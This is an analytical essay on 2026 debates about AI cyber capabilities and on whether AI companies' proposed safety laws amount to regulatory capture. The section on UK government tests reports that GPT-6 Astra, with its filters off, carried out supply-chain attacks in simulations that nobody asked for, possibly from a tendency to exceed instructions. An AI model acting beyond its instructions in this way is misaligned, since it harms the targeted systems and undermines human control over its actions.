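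Even if Marcus is right about the trend, Anthropic could still be right about the danger. In February 2026, before either model appeared, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model exactly on the trend may still be the first able to take over a network.

### Could smaller models find the same flaws?

Stanislav Fort works at AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding security flaws, so he has a commercial interest in showing that nobody needs Mythos. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* draws its evidence from small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. Fort gave eight of them the part of the FreeBSD operating system that contained one of Anthropic's showcase flaws, and all eight spotted it. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight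 worked out the whole sequence.

Sceptics, including Marcus, cited this widely. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Fort gave the models the right piece of code and some hints, whereas Mythos had to search through a whole project. A reader then suggested the fairer test of showing the models the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort gave it to six models three times each. Only one recognised every time that the flaw was gone, and three reported a flaw every time. A tool that raises so many false alarms would overwhelm the volunteers who maintain free software.

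AISLE later built a simple program that uses small models to scan a whole codebase without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the program detected the same FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests. AISLE already knew about the flaw when it ran these tests, but it also reports new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed.

But AISLE does not claim to have matched Mythos at writing exploits. The FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, and the flaw let an attacker send only about 304 at a time, so Mythos split the instructions across 15 requests. None of Fort's models proposed this, though several suggested other workarounds, which he did not test.

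Epoch AI similarly concludes that Mythos was clearly much better at writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws is uncertain. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations reported in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had just paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

Fort's results weaken the case that Anthropic had something unique to withhold, but they do not make the hacking threat smaller. If models that anyone can download can find serious flaws, criminals have less need for Anthropic's model than its announcement implied.

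### What the maintainers fixed

The people who maintain the software can best judge whether the flaws were real. Mythos's strongest endorsement came from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. A 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

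curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, had the opposite experience. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, describes it in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team spent several hours on them and decided that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. He concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing". But curl was an unusually hard test, since other AI tools had already led to between two and three hundred fixes in the previous 8 to 10 months. Stenberg also thinks that AI tools in general are far better at finding flaws than the older kind. By late May, his project was receiving security reports at twice the 2025 rate and had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication. He doubts that Mythos is special, but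 he has no doubt that AI has made flaws easier to find.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, Anthropic and six security firms had checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% of these to be real and 62.4% to be high or critical. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic's figures for flaws of every severity, quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026), are 1,596 reported and 97 patched.

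The security expert Bruce Schneier found these numbers suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he calls the project "a fantastic PR move", objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details, and says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. His objection to the secrecy is fair, but without the details he cannot establish his own claim about Mythos either. The low number of repairs also has an innocent explanation, since maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

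That explanation was weaker nearly five months into the project, when Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, went through Anthropic's public list. He counted 202 flaws fixed and 245 reports withdrawn, which made him doubt Anthropic's claim that about 91% of its findings were real (Garrity 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The withdrawals alone do not refute the claim, since they make up 9% of the 2,736 entries on the list, about what Anthropic's figure would predict. The larger uncertainty is how many reports maintainers will reject among the 2,096 they had received but not confirmed as fixed.

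Garrity's figures on severity are more damaging. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. In April, Anthropic had reported that its own contractors gave exactly the same rating as Claude in 89% of 198 cases. Maintainers may be tempted to play down flaws in their own work, but they also know how people use it. A gap this large suggests that Anthropic's early totals of serious flaws were too high.

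Nobody can yet say whether the restriction prevented any attacks. Anthropic predicted that such tools would make cyberattacks more frequent and more destructive if they lacked safeguards. It then withheld the tool from people who might have carried out such attacks and so confirmed the prediction. In October it widened access, but security professionals still had to apply to use Mythos 5.1, a later version, and show that they qualified.

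### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the GPT-6.1 Astra that it later shelved, but withheld some of the model's capabilities. On 7 August 2026, the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The 2025 edition reserves it for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

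On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. It had never before given a model that rating for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI had announced that its product was dangerous and then chosen who could use the dangerous part, which looks a lot like what Altman had mocked in April.

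AISI provided an outside check on 28 September, having tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which spreads through software that other organisations install, in 29.2% of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3%. The result shows that Astra without its filters can carry out a serious attack, at least in a simulation. It is less useful for judging the rating. Nobody had asked for these attacks, so the increase may come partly from a greater tendency to exceed instructions rather than from greater skill. A simulation also cannot show how Astra would do against real, well-defended systems.

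### How much outsiders could confirm

Each company made a claim about what its model could do and a forecast of what people would do with it. Outsiders have at least partly confirmed all three claims about ability, but none of the forecasts. Of the three models, only GPT-2 has been fully released, and the forecast was wrong, at least about that model. Because the companies kept the most dangerous abilities of Mythos and Astra from the public, the lack of a catastrophe doesn't show either that they exaggerated or that the restrictions worked.

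According to Garrity, Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings for Mythos. About a tenth of them had reached its public list, where outsiders could examine them, and maintainers had fixed fewer than 1%. Anthropic's dashboard gave a higher number of repairs, 421, which he could not reconcile with the list. Anthropic has promised to publish the documents behind its April hashes within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the software's maintainers, but this deadline does not cover flaws it has not reported.

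## Would the rules AI companies ask for shut out their rivals?

A company can be right that its model is dangerous and still propose a safety law that hurts its competitors. Judging the charge of regulatory capture therefore requires looking at which companies would have to obey the proposed laws and how much obeying would cost them.

### How an industry can gain from regulation

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can forbid people to compete, which no company can do alone, and an industry can offer politicians votes and money in return. Each member of the public loses only a little, so few object. Stigler thought industries especially wanted control over who could enter the market.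 For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let in any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks competed for their freight, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. The limits tended to be higher in states where farms had more trucks, and in states where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

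In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. A company that tries to ruin a competitor by selling below cost loses money at once and may never get it back. If it raises the competitor's costs instead, the competitor has to charge more or sell less, and the company can raise its own prices straight away. Even if the competitor stays in business, the company gains whenever the price it can charge for its current output rises by more than its own average cost.

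Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules win political support. Laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays pleased both Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who faced no legal competition that day. The Baptists, who could be sincere, gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law. An AI company can play both roles, since its staff may fear AI while its lobbyists notice which version of a safety law would suit the business.

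These theories show how a company could benefit from regulation, but a benefit does not prove capture. A law requiring smoke alarms benefits the companies that make them, but it also saves lives. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), wanted a stricter standard. Under the test in Carpenter's chapter, an accuser has to make a disputable claim about what the public interest requires, then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. The accuser also has to show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

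Nobody could yet meet that standard for the national laws that AI companies proposed in 2026, because Congress had passed none of them by the start of December. Critics could show only that a proposal would shut out competitors if it became law.

### What a fixed cost does to a small company

Suppose, for example, that a safety law makes every AI developer spend $10 million a year on tests, reports and lawyers. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, but 20% for a company with $50 million, which is probably more than the smaller company's whole profit. If the law weakens competition enough for the large company to raise its prices by more than 0.02% without losing sales, the large company makes more money than it did before the law.

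Now suppose that Congress exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. The small company pays nothing, and a company just above the threshold pays 2% of its revenue, which would rarely put it out of business. But a company with revenue of $499 million would have to pay $10 million if it grew by another $2 million. Congress could avoid this by phasing the duties in.

Waiting for a licence can hurt a start-up more than the cost of getting one. A start-up with enough cash for 18 months would use up a third of it during a six-month wait without selling anything, whereas a large company could keep selling its other products.

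| Part of the law | Likely to shut out small rivals | Unlikely to shut them out |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every developer, or everyone above a low computing threshold | Only developers with large revenue or research spending |
| Fees and fines | The same sum for everyone | A share of revenue |
| Permission to release a model | A licence in advance, with no deadline for the decision | A fixed deadline, or a regulator that has to justify blocking a release |
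| Choice of inspectors | Large companies choose or fund them | Random assignment, paid for from a common fund |
| Duties after release | Control over every copy of the model | Duties that a developer can complete before release |

### From Altman's licences to Sacks and Clark

The accusation became common after Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He suggested a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Licensing is close to the control over entry that Stigler described. But Altman also told the senators that he did not want to slow down smaller companies or open-source developers. The same month, he and two colleagues at OpenAI warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar", where the bar was superintelligence (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to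 control a superintelligence*).

The investor Marc Andreessen borrowed Yandle's terms in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI suppliers and protected them from start-ups and free software. In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture.

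These critics had interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, Ng runs an investment fund, and Meta was giving away its Llama models. They were still right that a licence can be a serious barrier, particularly for a developer that gives its model away and earns nothing from it directly.

In October 2025 Anthropic's Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay that called AI a "real and mysterious creature" and urged the public to demand more openness from AI companies. David Sacks replied by accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture and said it was chiefly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

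Amodei answered a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. This is only partly convincing, because the start-ups that buy from Anthropic mostly build on its models, while those that train their own compete with it. A costly rule could turn some of those competitors into customers. He also replied, more convincingly, that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted developers with revenue below $500 million.

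### Which companies would the 2026 rules cover?

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published in June, is the most detailed of the companies' national proposals. It would apply only to developers that meet two conditions. They develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs, and they have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research and development budget above $1 billion a year.

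The company in the example with revenue of $50 million would almost certainly be exempt. In July 2025, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* offered $100 million in revenue as an example of where the line might be, and invited start-ups to comment. Anthropic has since raised its proposed line to $500 million, which it would hardly have done if it wanted to burden small rivals.

Sacks objects mainly to the computing threshold. In October he wrote that an "Anthropic-written safety bill" was circulating in Congress and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He repeated the objection on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times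 the proposed threshold of 10²⁵.

He is right that 10²⁵ FLOP is low. If Nvidia's H100 chips run at 40% of their top speed and rent for $2 an hour each, that much computing costs roughly $14 million, which many start-ups could afford. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion. A computing test set at 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore, on its own, cover many companies far from the frontier.

But Anthropic's June framework combines the computing test with a revenue and spending test, which exempts small companies. Sacks has a strong case if the draft law lacks that second test. If the law includes it, his warning about small start-ups is mostly wrong, although fast-growing ones will eventually reach $500 million.

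Sacks also says that a start-up or an ordinary business that fine-tunes an open-weight model, or trains it further for its own purposes, "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion piece in OhmyNews that takes his side, quotes the remark in English. Anthropic's definition does not specify whether fine-tuning a model counts as "developing" it. Even if it does, a bank that adapted a model for its call centre would be covered only if it made more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research.

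The exemption weakens the rules' protection against dangerous models. Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Stanislav Fort's tests, in which small open-weight models spotted one of the flaws used to showcase Mythos, give this worry some support. Under the June framework, a company that earned nothing and spent $900 million a year on research would be exempt no matter how dangerous its model was. Anthropic suggests that the law might later need a threshold based on what models can do, because the computing power needed to train a dangerous one may fall. Such a threshold would cover more of the dangerous models, but it could also cover small companies that are now exempt, which would strengthen Sacks's argument.

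Anthropic's framework could also burden open-weight developers for a reason unrelated to their size. In extreme cases, a regulator could order a company to restrict access to a model it has already released. Anthropic could comply because Claude runs on computers that it controls or rents, but a developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. Meta could easily pay for the tests and reports, but it could not obey such an order for an open-weight model.

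### Who would inspect the models?

Amodei and Hassabis proposed different kinds of inspector. In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the law was moving far too slowly for AI. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before they fly. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, qualified outsiders would test AI models for dangers such as hacking and loss of control, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed.

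Hassabis preferred something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American stockbrokers fund and the government supervises. Ramzanali and Lenhart trace the idea to an essay he published in the summer, which Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised.

Sacks treats the two plans as the same. Freedom Bunker reports that in August he called the "self" in "self-regulatory" a "total fig leaf" for a government agency that would approve models before release. His "DMV for AI" comparison is mainly a complaint about delay.

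The strength of his objection depends on which of Anthropic's proposals he means. Under the June framework, the agency would read companies' published test results and outside reviews instead of having to approve every model in advance. It could act if it found one of four violations, such as the use of an unqualified evaluator. Anthropic also offered Congress the option of requiring the agency to go to court before blocking anything. The framework would cover only a few companies, so the queue should be short.

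Amodei's proposal of 30 November is tougher and gives Sacks more to object to. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and the government could block training as well as release. HotAir's hostile article *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) sets out these terms and notes that the government would have to follow a defined administrative process. The time limits in that process would matter greatly to any company just large enough for the law to cover.

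The choice of evaluators has caused more suspicion than the choice of agency. In September, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops in the companies' offices, and named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a suitable group. Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". HotAir goes further, claiming that Anthropic and the people around it directly control all the institutions such regulation would rely on, and mentions Amodei's wife and a roommate.

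Shared donors and personal ties are good reasons not to let an evaluator assess a particular company, but they do not amount to control. They could make the evaluator lenient with Anthropic, which would be bad for safety, or harsh with Anthropic's competitors, which would be capture. Harsh evaluations could shut out a competitor only if the law required the evaluator's approval to sell a model.

Anthropic's June framework offers some protection against both. Evaluators could not have a financial interest in the developer and would have to disclose their funding, and the government might assign them at random and pay them from a common fund. But the ban on financial interests does not clearly cover an evaluator that owns no shares in Anthropic but has donors who do. Congress would have to close that gap to satisfy Sacks.

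Others doubt that the evaluators would have any power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a newsletter post about the same essay, he adds that bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compares the evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

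### Would an agreement to slow down be a cartel?

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google privately agreed to delay their next models, a court might well treat that as such an agreement, even if the companies said they did it for safety.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that, because of antitrust law, it would help if the government were to "mediate or at least enable" the companies' talks about slowing down. The quotation appears in *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Patriot Post column by Erick Erickson, who admits at the end that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of it. Critics say that Amodei asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which is a stronger request than the one they quote. Sacks read the proposal as a request to suspend the law "so you can form a cartel". Amodei did not use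 the word "exemption", but the companies would probably need one in the end, because government mediation would not by itself make an unlawful agreement lawful.

A barrier to entry harms competitors, but a cartel whose members hold back their products harms customers and helps competitors outside it. According to Erickson's column, the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leading companies stopped for four months while everyone else continued, they would lose that lead. A slowdown would therefore protect their position only if a law bound outsiders too. A company that cared only about safety would want the same law, because slowing down alone would achieve little while others continued.

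A company that asks Congress for a limit, as Amodei did in November, also avoids much of the antitrust problem. In a 1961 case about a railway campaign against truckers, the Supreme Court ruled that competitors may jointly ask the government for a law even if it would hurt their rivals. If Congress set the pace, the companies would also not have to agree on it among themselves.

### Lina Khan's opposite complaint

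Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2021 to 2025, thinks the companies want too little government. In an op-ed published after the White House meeting of 29 September, she said Amodei's plan would let the companies police themselves with the help of an antitrust exemption. She compared it to Meta's efforts to govern itself from about 2018, which she thinks were meant to hold off government scrutiny. Jury trials later revealed that Meta had concealed evidence that its products seriously harmed young people.

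Khan fears what Carpenter and Moss's book calls "corrosive capture", in which an industry weakens regulation or keeps it weak. Stigler was mostly interested in a different kind, in which an industry uses strong rules against newcomers.

The accord the companies signed at the White House fits her description. It calls for internal controls to stop AI products from hacking outside systems, a team inside each company to check that they work as intended, external auditors, and an independent committee of the board. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* lists these terms and notes that government oversight is missing. Gary Marcus summed up the accord as "We agree not to be regulated". The accord is voluntary, so it cannot keep a start-up out of the market, but it could do harm if Congress treated it as a substitute for law.

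The Los Angeles Times also suspects the companies of choosing a weak regulator. In June, OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the government's standards institute, be the main overseer of AI. The institute also runs a consortium on AI standards, to which nearly every AI company belongs. The newspaper compares this to 2022, when the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried asked Congress to put his industry under an underfunded commodities regulator so that it would avoid the tougher Securities and Exchange Commission. The comparison is suggestive, but belonging to the consortium does not show that the companies would control the Center.

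Khan's description is less fair to Anthropic's other proposals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June, Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory. By 30 November he was writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by Mowshowitz). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) points out that Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress, so Amodei may have expected more regulation whether he asked for it or not.

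Khan would start with existing laws. Companies that sell defective products or act negligently can be sued, and consumer protection law forbids deceptive practices. She also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies. Some conservatives agree with her about liability. Strom (2026), in *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*, thinks liability would curb recklessness far better than new regulation.

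Liability burdens newcomers less than a fixed cost does, because a company that harms nobody pays little. But it works badly for very large harms. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that people take too little care when the damage they might do exceeds what they own. A start-up worth $50 million would lose the same $50 million whether it caused $50 million in damage or $10 billion.

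Erickson complains in a column that Amodei left liability out of his September essay because it would cost Anthropic money. But Anthropic had already written in June that obeying a federal safety law should not give a company immunity under state law. Amodei repeated the point in November and added that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A company that wanted regulation to protect it from liability would have asked for that immunity.

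The FTC, Khan's former agency, was already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An FTC official confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation concerns safety and began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The FTC enforces both consumer protection and antitrust law, but a safety investigation is not evidence that it suspects the companies of forming a cartel or shutting out competitors.

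### Limits on the speed and power of AI

On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders asked for limits on progress itself. Such limits would affect competition among the large companies more than they would affect start-ups.

ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026) describes two ways Amodei offered to control the pace of the whole industry, besides the waiting period before a company may use a much stronger model to build the next one. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or forbid models above a certain level of capability until their safety had improved to match. He prefers the second because it gives companies a direct reason to make their models safer.

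A limit on computing power would mostly restrain the richest companies. Amodei's preferred option would exempt a start-up until it built a very capable model, but the start-up would then need safety research that the large companies had already been paying for. The government could make this easier by publishing the safety methods it had accepted, so that newcomers could copy them.

OhmyNews suspects that Amodei's real target was Google. Freedom Bunker reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and claimed first place on an index of coding agents. Google can afford any compliance cost, but a waiting period might slow it down just as it was overtaking Anthropic. The timing fits this suspicion. However, Anthropic had asked for mandatory testing in June and for slower progress in September, before any of those models appeared. The waiting period would also bind Anthropic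 whenever it was ahead. Progressive critics think the proposal would require too little of every company. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman say that competition drives progress and prevents a concentration of power, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI openly gives a commercial reason for wanting common standards. It lost ground when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports its argument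 that shared rules would let companies be careful without falling behind.

OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and will publish its progress on it.

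A start-up with a weak model would be well short of any such threshold, whatever its revenue. For the large companies, much would depend on who ran the measurement, because perplexity varies with the text a model has to predict and with how that text is split into pieces. A company that chose the test could influence which competitors reached the limit first.

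## What have AI companies actually lobbied for?

AI companies' letters to legislators, paid lobbying and campaign money mostly show them trying to weaken rules or to replace state laws with a single national one. OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for limits on AI in November 2026, but lobbying and spending are better evidence of what a company wants, because an essay by its chief executive commits it to very little. Anthropic has supported more regulation than the others, although the federal bill it drafted was in important ways weaker than one already before Congress. There is less evidence of companies seeking strict rules to shut out rivals, and the best example concerns Chinese rivals rather than American start-ups.

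### What researchers have found about capture

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked which outcomes would count as regulatory capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put some goals far ahead of others. David Sacks, by contrast, worries that capture will produce rules too burdensome for start-ups.

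In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said companies exert influence through agenda-setting, which means affecting which problems and solutions officials discuss. Experts mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and companies' control over what officials learn about the technology in 9. Influence through the media and officials' deference to people of high status each came up in 7. These are informed opinions from interviews that took place before most of the American laws on frontier AI existed, so they cannot show how often the influence changed a law.

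Later research supports parts of this account. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Leach studied the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024, including the one where Sam Altman called for licences. She found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and used their accounts of AI's past and future to argue for particular kinds of regulation. That looks like agenda-setting, although Congress passed no frontier AI law as a result. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use safety tests and alignment techniques to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The legal paper *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the philosopher Thomas Metcalf, who gives three reasons AI regulation is prone to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators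 do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has the most useful evidence about outcomes. It compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest ones failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. Either regulatory capture through weak rules or ordinary caution among legislators would produce this result, so the positions that companies took on each bill matter too.

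### Who supported which laws

| Measure | Main requirements | Who escaped the main duties | Supported or accepted it | Opposed it or tried to weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024), rules for general-purpose models | Technical documentation; for the most powerful models, also risk assessment, testing and incident reports | Models below the "systemic risk" level, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the 2025 code of practice | OpenAI lobbied to narrow an early draft; Meta refused to sign the code |
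| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | A safety plan, the ability to shut a model down, yearly outside audits | Developers of new models that cost under $100 million to train | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| California SB 53 (2025) | A published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Companies with revenue of $500 million or less, from the heaviest duties | Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz criticised it; OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European arrangements to count instead |
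| New York RAISE Act (signed in 2025, in force from 2027) | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Companies with revenue of $500 million or less, in the final version | Anthropic; OpenAI, while preferring a federal law | Andreessen Horowitz; a trade group that includes Google and Meta |
| Federal preemption, as proposed in 2025 | A ten-year freeze on state AI laws | Not applicable | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz favoured overriding state laws | Anthropic opposed the freeze |

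OpenAI's conduct in Europe is the best-known case of a company praising regulation in public while trying to narrow it in private. In June 2023, a month after Altman proposed licences to the Senate, Time published *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The magazine had obtained a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent in September 2022 to European officials, who were considering whether to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk, which would have imposed demanding legal duties. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. The draft AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk.

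*Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023), an academic paper on regulating language models, called OpenAI's white paper the most recent example of regulatory capture. But sending a paper to officials is ordinary lobbying, and the final law placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for the most powerful ones. OpenAI's argument was also partly reasonable, since it is hard to assign one level of risk to a model that drafts both recipes and medical advice. Still, the episode shows that OpenAI was not seeking the strictest rules available.

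SB 1047 is a better test of whether large companies want to exclude small ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, which its opponents said would crush start-ups and entrench the largest developers. If the three companies had believed this and wanted that result, they should have supported the bill, or at least stayed quiet. In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government.

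Anthropic took a middle course on the bill, which was the strictest American AI bill of its time. In July 2024 the company asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and to focus on punishing companies after a catastrophe instead of policing their safety plans in advance. Partly in response, legislators weakened the bill by dropping the agency and limiting the state's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain of this.

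Newsom vetoed it anyway. One of his reasons was that small models could be "equally or even more dangerous", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws*. That is an argument for regulating more companies, so the veto did not simply give the industry what it had asked for.

SB 53 required much less, with no outside audits or shutdown mechanism. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, companies would have to publish their security policies, disclose their risk analyses and report incidents within 15 days. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, though it said it would prefer federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations". Endorsing it committed Anthropic to few changes. Three months earlier, Dario Amodei had pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies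 voluntarily, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. A law requiring such policies would mainly have affected companies that did not already publish them.

Other companies often left the opposition to trade associations. Homeland Security Newswire reports that NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sent a letter asking Governor Kathy Hochul to veto New York's RAISE Act. Membership lets a company oppose a law without doing so under its own name, though not every member necessarily agreed with the letter.

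Amodei says that Anthropic also helped to pass SB 315, an Illinois transparency law, in early 2026. This record is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company secretly wants no rules. Given the revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, it is also hard to reconcile with a plan to shut out small companies.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the bill would require developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and report any imminent danger within 72 hours.

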